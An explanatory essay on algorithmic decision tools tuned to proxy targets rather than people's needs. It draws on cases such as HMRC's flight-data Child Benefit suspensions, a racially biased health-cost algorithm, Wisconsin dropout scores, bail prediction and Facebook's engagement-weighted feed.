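# When AI decision tools are tuned for the wrong target: engagement, savings and speed against what people need

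## What does it mean for a decision tool to pursue the wrong target?

AI decision tools are programs that rank, score, approve or flag cases, such as claims for a welfare office, treatments for a health insurer or posts for a reader's feed. Each has a target, the quantity that its makers train or tune it to raise or lower. The target can differ from the need, which is what the people who work with the tool, or the people it decides about, require from it. The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people between August and October 2025 after software matched them to flight records that suggested a long stay abroad, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By late July 2026, staff had found that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money and about 9,300 were not, HMRC's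 chief executive told a parliamentary committee in a letter (Marks, 2026).

That software compared two databases without machine learning, and staff made each suspension by hand. A tool that learns takes more steps to build. Someone first chooses a label, which is the recorded outcome the tool is to predict, such as "an investigator found an overpayment". A model learns from past cases to predict the label and gives each new case a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the agency opens an enquiry; otherwise it pays as usual. Then a manager judges the result by a metric such as money saved, or a contract sets the metric. The label, the model's scores, the threshold and the metric can each fail to match what people need.

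### Four points of entry

The label is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) notes that designers have settled for re-arrests as a proxy in criminal justice and medical cost as a proxy for health. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "outcome measurement error" for a systematic gap between the outcome experts care about and its recorded proxy. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) retell an example from Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the items in medical records that best predict a stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The label was a billing code, which patients received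 only if they had access to care, went to a doctor and got the right tests, so the model had largely learned who uses health care.

HMRC treated people as no longer living in the UK if airline passenger data showed them absent for more than 12 weeks. The data include people who booked and then cancelled, and they omit ferries and trains, so someone who flew out and returned by ferry appeared never to have come back. Residents of Northern Ireland could also fly out and return over the land border from Ireland. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 people there who received an enquiry were entitled to the benefit. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes the general problem that a label can be less accurate for some groups than for others, so whoever chooses the label also chooses which groups it is less accurate for.

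Even when the label is sound, training a model involves further choices. Training searches for the settings that minimize a "loss", a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) observes that designers sometimes pick a loss simply because it is easy to compute with. Choosing a loss that counts a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged family as equally bad is a policy decision, though perhaps one that nobody discussed. The training records also reflect past decisions. If doctors gave their frailest patients extra care and it worked, the records will show those patients doing well, and a model may learn that frail patients are in little danger. A good score against one chosen label can hide such faults. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that an algorithm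 may pass this sort of test even though it mainly predicts something it should not, such as race.

Setting a threshold involves a judgement about how much harm a mistaken flag may do. The match covered the previous 12 months in HMRC's 2024 pilot but five years in the 2025 rollout, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the work had begun. What happens after a flag matters as much as where the threshold is set. HMRC at first stopped payments on the day it opened an enquiry. Since March 2026, the same sort of flag has led to a letter, and the claimant has at least a month to answer before any suspension.

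HMRC tracked the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had no direct measure of what claimants went through, though it counted their phone calls and could track complaints about Child Benefit checks as a whole. Calls rose while complaints did not, and by mid-October 2025 the calls had made the problem clear.

### Buyer, operator and person affected

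The word "need" is unclear unless we specify whose need we mean. The buyer is the company or agency that pays for a tool and sets its terms. The operator is the official, clinician or officer who works with its output. The person affected is the patient, claimant, suspect or reader whom the output concerns. "User" can mean either the operator or the person affected. A caseworker uses a benefit tool, but officials may also call claimants users of the service, so "the tool works well for its users" can be true of one group and false of the other. Companies tune social media feeds for engagement (clicks, viewing time and other recorded behaviour), and the reader of a feed is both operator and person affected.

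In the Child Benefit case, HMRC was both the buyer and the user of the tool, and the Treasury gave it extra money for staff. Based on the pilot, HMRC forecast that it would save about £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually asks for £3. By HMRC's own count, the first rollout saved £60 million.

The operators fared worse. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not free in time, so it brought in temporary workers. In the pilot, staff had checked each match against payroll tax records before opening an enquiry, and that step alone had removed 12% of the matches. HMRC judged this check too complicated for the newcomers and moved it to the end of the process. These workers needed a list of cases worth investigating and the means to judge them, but three in five of the claims on the list they got had nothing wrong with them. HMRC then had to handle more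 than 22,500 phone calls.

Claimants lost the income immediately. Those whose flights were to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. In its assessment beforehand, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people. It later backdated the payments it restored.

HMRC, the buyer, bore some of the cost itself. It had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year, but it stopped opening new enquiries while staff sorted out the old ones, and Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the £350 million estimated in 2024. The tool produced a good figure on the metric HMRC was watching, but it didn't fully meet HMRC's needs.

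Laufer and colleagues treat this as a general hazard of optimisation, because the objective reflects the interests of those who write it, while harm can fall on outsiders who had no part in the decision and may not know of it. They add that the mathematics cannot show whether somebody left a value out carelessly or on purpose. That requires knowing the history, which in this case points to carelessness. Operations, analysis and policy staff dropped the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025, and no single senior official was responsible for the whole.

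Even when a tool's design includes the outsider's need, it matters whether that need is an objective or a constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private firm could maximise profit subject to a minimum of service in poor districts, or a public agency could maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include the same two values, but the firm has no reason to provide more than the minimum.

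### Goodhart's law and three causes of mismatch

The problem with using measures as targets is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by steering monetary quantities that had moved steadily with it. In most cases, as Thomas and Uminsky recount, the relationship then broke down. Goodhart remarked on this in 1975, Keith Hoskin reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised the version people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have described a related problem earlier. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell noticed that people exploit a metric once it is in use, whereas Goodhart's point was that a statistical relationship may not survive a change in the rules.

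Machine learning is unusually vulnerable to Goodhart's law because training pushes a measure as far as it will go. But people now use "Goodhart" loosely for any bad metric, and three causes should be treated separately.

Sometimes the proxy was poor from the start. The stroke label recorded health care use even before anyone optimised for it, and the Home Office had told HMRC in advance that travel data alone could not establish where a person lives. Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, explains little here because these measures were already poor.

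In other cases the proxy tracks the need reasonably well over the ordinary range, but less well once it is optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers. Suppose long answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. The model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse when such failures occur. They treat the measure as M = G + D, where G is the true goal and D the discrepancy, and consider selecting the cases with the highest M. If extreme values of D are much rarer than extreme values of G, the top cases are mostly good ones. If D has the longer tail, the top fills up with cases in which the measure is badly wrong. They call Goodhart's law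 weak where further optimisation is merely useless for the goal, and strong where it does harm. A measure can therefore track the goal closely on average and still fail at the extremes, which is where a tool that picks the top few cases operates.

The remaining cause is that people change their behavior in response to the measure. When the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 69%. Part of that gap may be due to patients misremembering how long they waited. The people who respond can be operators, like these hospitals, or the people affected, like sellers who buy fake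 reviews to climb a ranking.

The causes need different tests. A pilot can expose a poor proxy, because staff can check the tool's flags against the facts. It is much less likely to expose gaming, because people have had little reason to game the tool yet. It may also miss the effect of optimisation if it is run at low pressure.

### Base rate, precision and recall

How badly a flagging tool performs depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property the tool is meant to detect. Recall is the share of those cases that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that actually have the property.

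Take 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2% contain a serious error. A tool catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| No serious error | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Recall is 80%. Precision is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25%, so about three in four flagged claimants have done nothing seriously wrong. Precision is low, even though both error rates look respectable, because serious errors are so rare that 5% of the claims without one outnumber 80% of the claims with one. If 20% of the claims had contained a serious error, the same tool would have flagged 16,000 correctly and 4,000 wrongly, a precision of 80%. A stricter threshold can also raise precision, but the tool would miss more errors. If the threshold cut the wrongful flags to 1% and recall to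 50%, the tool would flag 1,000 claims correctly and 980 wrongly, and it would miss 1,000 errors instead of 400.

The 2% is realistic, since HMRC put fraud and error at 2.0% of Child Benefit spending in 2024-25, although the share of claims may differ. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other British benefits, put benefit fraud at 2.2%.

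Precision in practice varies a good deal, even for one tool. DWP justified an algorithm that picks Housing Benefit claims for review by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases had the wrong payment. After three years of use, the share was one in three, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the campaign group Big Brother Watch's account of data it obtained from the department. The group puts the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million. Precision could have fallen because the pilot cases were unrepresentative, or because earlier reviews had already corrected the worst claims and so lowered the base rate, but the two figures aren't enough to tell which. They aren't enough to calculate recall either, which would require checking a sample of the claims that the algorithm passed over.

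Suppose a manager judges the tool in the table only by the money it recovers. All of that money comes from the 1,600 correct flags, so the 4,900 wrongful ones don't affect her total. A rival tool with the same 1,600 correct flags but only 490 wrongful ones would produce the same total. Worse, she can raise the total by lowering the threshold, because each extra claim checked may recover money and none can reduce the total. The only deterrent is the cost of staff time, which is small when the first step is a standard letter.

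There are two similar views of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. DWP credits its Targeted Case Reviews of these claims with saving £1.7 billion, while the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, finds payment errors in only 21% of the reviews, as reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Both figures can be right. The department is now testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. The 21% doesn't measure that model's performance, but a model that chooses well should raise that percentage, and the savings total would not show whether it had. HMRC similarly estimated its savings at £60 million but could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, it had taken to restore a suspended payment.

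## Can an accurate prediction still fail the person it is about?

A model can predict its label accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. The best-known example is a commercial tool that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on the tool to identify the patients who will benefit most.

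For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the tool's scores, the data behind them and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely get such access. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

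Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with equal scores. If a score measures need, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Comparing the two groups' average scores would have shown almost nothing, since Black patients averaged the 52nd percentile and White patients the 50th.

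The tool was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Because they had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the model learned that pattern. Even patients with equal spending could have unequal needs, because more of the spending on Black patients went to things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported. The cost predictions were accurate, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a set of slides on the study. Checking them against actual costs would therefore have missed the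 fault.

The researchers simulated removing the disparity by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally healthy in both groups. The Black share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to a summary in *Research Insights*, published by the health research foundation NIHCM, they also tried several alternative algorithms and judged each by how far it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score. They later offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove similar bias from their algorithms. The tool was still in use in early 2023, when a critical review of prediction tools identified it as Optum's ImpactPro and listed health care costs as its target.

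The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would gain most from the programme. Even with a better label, an accurate prediction of illness would not show whether that assumption is correct.

### The case against predictive optimisation

That review appears in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). Predictive optimisation means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then using the prediction to make a decision about them. The paper illustrates the definition with college admissions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is applying a rule that people wrote. If it trains a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, it is automating their judgement. It is doing predictive optimisation only if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits the applicants with the best predictions. HMRC's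 matching of flight records falls outside the definition because it involved neither machine learning nor a forecast.

The method is appealing because it seems to spare officials the work of writing a policy. They name an outcome, and whatever predicts it best becomes the rule. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and chose eight for close study that were consequential, still in use and reasonably well documented. For each, they distinguish what the tool is supposed to predict from the label it is trained to predict.

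| Tool | Supposed to predict | Outcome it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, and the bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whom to interview or hire |
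| Navigate | Dropping out of education | Varies, for example enrolment until next autumn | Which students to offer support |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Which patients get extra care |
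| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price |

Wang and colleagues call the gap between the second and third columns target-construct mismatch. It is one of the seven flaws they find in these tools, and ImpactPro is their leading example.

An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a student is likely to leave school because she is planning to move to another city, tutoring will do little. The decision can also change the predicted outcome. A judge who sets a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.

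A third flaw is that the training data rarely match the place where an agency uses the tool. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

Wang and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. One of their examples is a sepsis tool for which the health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while a later study found 0.63. (AUC is the probability that the tool scores a random patient who gets sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) Sepsis is an odd example for a claim about social outcomes, because it is a disease. A better example is COMPAS, which had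 access to 137 facts about a defendant but predicted only about as well as a simple model given two.

The fifth flaw concerns differences between groups that no adjustment of the algorithm can remove. Suppose a tool has 60% recall and 50% precision in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group 100 people will reoffend, and in the other 300. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 60 people and wrongly flags another 60, or 6.7% of the 900 who will not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 180, or 25.7% of the 700 who will not. Someone who will not reoffend is almost four times as likely to be flagged in the second group, although a flag is equally reliable in both. Equalising the false alarm rates would make flags more reliable in one group than in the other, and choosing which to equalise is a political decision.

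People must also be able to contest a decision, and explaining a complex model and hearing appeals use up the savings that developers promise. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS outputs, and defendants cannot correct the information it uses. None of the eight tools seemed to give people an adequate way to challenge a decision.

The last flaw is Goodhart's law, which here means that people change their behaviour to suit a measure. An American proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how many years of life each patient was likely to gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive to look after failing kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

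Wang and colleagues argue that because these flaws arise from steps that every such tool requires, we should presume that a new tool has them until its developer shows otherwise. Developers sell the tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis, so a tool that does not deliver those things, they say, lacks even the minimum condition for legitimacy. The burden of proof now falls on civil society, which has to show harm in one tool after another. To shift that burden to developers, they offer 27 questions that a developer should answer before deployment. They would ask less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than of a court that predicts who will commit a crime.

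The review's evidence is uneven. It reports at least some support for every flaw in every tool, 56 combinations in all, but much of that support is what the researchers call partial or circumstantial, including research on similar tools and their own reasoning. All seven entries for Velogica, the life insurance tool, are partial or circumstantial. The researchers blame this partly on companies that publish little, which is fair, but the claim is still weaker for those tools. They also chose the eight tools for their importance, from sources that included the top 100 search results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, so the review shows that the flaws recur but not how often prediction tools fail. What would replace a tool also matters, as the researchers accept, because judges and written rules have faults too.

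### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student from the years before high school to predict whether they would graduate on time. School staff could log in each year and see their students labelled as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained nearly a decade of the system's data and models for *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

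The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk, and the AUC was 0.80. The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time, but accurate ranking matters more than accurate scores to a school that only wants to decide which students to see first.

It is harder to establish whether the labels helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of the cutoff between labels. Comparing all high-risk students with all low-risk students would not isolate the effect of the labels, because the system labelled them differently based on existing differences. The system labelled a student high risk if the score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785, which put the cutoff at a score of about 0.755. Students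 with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 are practically identical, but the first got the high-risk label and the second the moderate one. If the high-risk label brings useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

The researchers estimated that the graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for students just inside the high-risk category than for similar students just outside it, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The estimate for moderate risk compared with low risk was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero. A five-point effect would be large, roughly the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included, and the data can't rule out an effect of zero. The method also can't measure the effect on students far from the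 cutoff, including those at greatest risk.

One plausible reason for a weak effect is that labeling students high-risk does not by itself help them. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, but it gave them no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what the schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

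The scores also differed between White and non-White students with the same chance of graduating. Among students whose real chance was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students said that the system labels White students "high risk" much less often, and that the label discourages those who receive it. White students can get the label less often overall, even though they are more likely to get it than non-White students at the same level of risk, because more non-White students are at risk. Being less likely to get the label at the same level of risk hurts non-White students if the label brings tutoring, but helps them if it mainly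 lowers a teacher's expectations. We can't tell which happened without records of what schools did with the labels.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Each model picked the 11% of students it rated at highest risk, the same share that the state's system labelled high risk. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. If the available help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group would raise the statewide rate by the same 0.55 points, because both groups have room for that gain.

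This argument assumes that the help works equally well for everyone in both groups. If it instead prevented a fixed fraction of dropouts, the full model would do about 22% better, because 39% of its group are future dropouts, compared with 32% of the other group. Perdomo and colleagues could not observe which assumption is closer to the truth. They point out that the school-level group had better attendance and test scores, so its members may be nearer to graduating and easier to help.

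School-level targeting misses struggling students in good schools, but it allows kinds of help that individual scores don't suggest, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup that targeting whole schools is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". These conclusions depend on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the researchers caution against applying them to somewhere like New York City.

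### Better predictions or more caseworkers

A government that wants to help more people can improve its predictions or pay for more staff to act on them. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) worked out when each is the better choice. In their model, β is the share of the population in need and α is the share the agency can see. They measure the system's value by its recall, the fraction of people in need it reaches. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones.

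Even with perfect predictions, an agency's capacity limits how many people in need it can reach. If it can see a share α of people and a share β are in need, with α no larger than β, it can reach at most α/β of those in need. For example, if 15% of jobseekers are heading for long-term unemployment and the employment service can see 5% of all jobseekers, it will reach at most a third of those who need help.

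Below the ceiling, both changes help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare them by a "prediction-access ratio":

gain in value from a small increase in α ÷ gain in value from an equal increase in R²

A ratio above 1 means that adding capacity helps more than improving prediction. They prove that, for outcomes and errors that follow bell curves, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no larger than β. They say most real programmes operate in roughly these conditions. Better prediction helps more at the two extremes. When an agency is choosing almost at random, even a crude model helps a lot, and when predictions are nearly perfect and capacity matches need, a little more accuracy removes the last mistakes.

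They checked this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, training a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and testing it on those from 2015. The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this sort. If the service saw the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, it would find 28% of those who went on to be out of work for over a year. Seeing 25% would find 56%. To find three quarters, it would have to see about 40%, although only 15% of jobseekers were in need. Over most of the range, raising the share of jobseekers seen by 0.1 again helped more than raising R² by 0.1. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model.

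The ratio leaves out costs, and raising capacity (α) may not cost the same as raising predictive accuracy (R²) by an equal amount. If the ratio is 2, extra capacity is the better buy until it costs more than twice as much as the matching improvement in prediction. Caseworkers have to be paid every year, but better prediction costs money too. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) points out that employment services already have large datasets and would have to collect richer information about each person. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues made capacity four times as expensive, better prediction became the right choice in more situations, but expanding capacity was still better where an agency could see very few people.

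More importantly, the model assumes that a false positive does no harm. That is reasonable when the worst result is an unnecessary meeting with a caseworker, but not for tools that impose a burden. If HMRC had doubled the number of Child Benefit enquiries it could open, it would have found more wrongful claims but also suspended payments to more families who were entitled to them. The measure also counts people reached rather than jobs found, so whether anything useful happens after someone is flagged remains an open question in Germany, as it does in Wisconsin.

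### Bail decisions and the case for prediction

The strongest evidence in favour of predictive tools comes from American bail hearings. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and by law must base that decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction and compared its choices with those of judges. Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both this paper and the health-cost study, so the two findings don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

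The work rests on the idea that some decisions require only a prediction. Kleinberg and co-authors had earlier given the example of carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues reply that such problems are rare and that they have found none in practice. Bail comes fairly close, though. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so detention prevents whichever of these the person would have done if released.

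Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have noticed something that is missing from the file, such as how a defendant behaved in court. An algorithm that would release people whom judges jailed may therefore be releasing the dangerous ones, and nobody could tell from the records. Estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants with similar files assumes that judges noticed nothing relevant outside those files.

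Kleinberg and colleagues got around this because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the defendants whom a lenient judge had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so the researchers could compare their recorded conduct with that of the defendants whom the strict judge released.

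Courts could use the predictions to cut failures to appear by an estimated 24.7% and other crime by an estimated 11.1% without jailing more people, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department summary. They could instead jail an estimated 42% fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data and report that the gains are possible while racial disparities fall. The gains are possible partly because judges respond to noise as if it were information. Mullainathan later described a system in which the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

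These gains come from simulations in which the algorithm decides. In practice, courts give judges a score that they can override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a judge who seems to make mistakes by the algorithm's measure might be pursuing another legitimate aim. The algorithm predicts a single outcome, while judges may care about violent crime in particular, or about racial inequality. They checked some of these possibilities and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. But they insist that anyone using such a tool must specify which outcomes count and how predictions lead to decisions. Wang and colleagues ask nearly the same of developers.

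Of the seven flaws, the study best answers the one about limits to prediction. Judges have to forecast defendants' behaviour even though it is hard to forecast, and a tool with modest accuracy can still predict better than they do. The study partly answers the flaw about training data, because it deals with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, although a tool could still fail in a county with different base rates. It also partly answers the worry about disparities, because a court could jail fewer people from every group, but the conflict between equal reliability and equal false alarm rates would remain.

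A missed court date is a fairly direct proxy for what the court wants to prevent, but an arrest is a much less direct proxy for a crime. The study does not address whether defendants can challenge a score, or what happens once they learn what raises it.

The remaining flaw concerns predictions and decisions. The study shows a gain over judges by treating jail and release as the only choices. Wang and colleagues object that courts have other options, and that predictive tools draw attention away from them. Some people who miss court might come if someone helped them get there. An algorithm that only picks whom to jail can't show how many would, so its gain over judges doesn't settle whether a court should spend its next dollar on better predictions or on getting defendants to their hearings.

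## Do feeds ranked for engagement give people what they want?

A social media company learns within seconds whether a reader liked a post, whereas a court may wait months to learn whether a released defendant turns up for trial. The company therefore has plenty of outcomes to train its models on, but it is much harder to tell from them what the reader wants.

The software that ranks a feed starts with a pool of candidate posts, many from accounts the reader follows. For each post, it predicts how likely the reader is to take each of several actions, such as liking, commenting or sharing. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Twitter, now called X, released its formula in 2023. It was the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it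 tell us?* The formula covered ten actions, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.35 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 = 0.65 |

Post B ranks first, although readers are four times as likely to like post A. This can happen even when both sets of predictions are accurate. The order depends on the weight given to comments. At a weight of 5 the posts tie, and below 5 post A ranks first. Post B might attract comments because it asks a good question or because it makes people furious, and the formula scores it the same either way.

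### Facebook's weights

In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) point to another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

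The company measured its success with a points system. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. These points were then multiplied by amounts that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If a comment were worth 30 points in the example above, post B would lead 1.25 to 0.50.

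Facebook built the first version in just over a month. In an internal note quoted by CNN, someone at Facebook asked how staff could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in that time. A spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had gone into the change, that Facebook had tested several versions, and that the old ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares.

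*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that emoji reactions had counted for five likes in Facebook's ranking formula since 2017. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. This is a fair reply to the headline, since the formula did not single out anger, but a site-wide average can hide what happens to political news. Nieman Lab (2021) cites an earlier report that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages after the 2018 change.

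The new ranking did much of what Facebook wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved. People also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

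Publishers and politicians then adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Both had interests of their own, and BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13%. But Facebook's researchers similarly concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed.

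Facebook later changed parts of the formula. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. Tests showed that reducing this component for civic and health information cut the spread of false posts, and the company made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it more widely, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, according to an internal memo. In the terms Laufer and colleagues use, engagement was the objective, and Facebook pursued accuracy only as far as that objective allowed. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. It had also reduced the weight of the angry emoji and then cut it to zero, according to *How Facebook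 Fills the Feed*.

### More use with less benefit

Engagement is convenient for a company because every visit produces a record of it, while few people answer surveys. The data also arrives quickly, so a company can show two versions of a feed to random groups and soon see which one people use more. Engagement is also close to what the company sells. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, session length and return visits represent attention that platforms can sell to advertisers. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020.

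In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that there would be a gap between engagement and what users want even if a company cared only about its users' happiness and not about advertising. They trace the gap to the assumption that people want whatever they choose. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest would like more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, refilling it might be the right thing to do.

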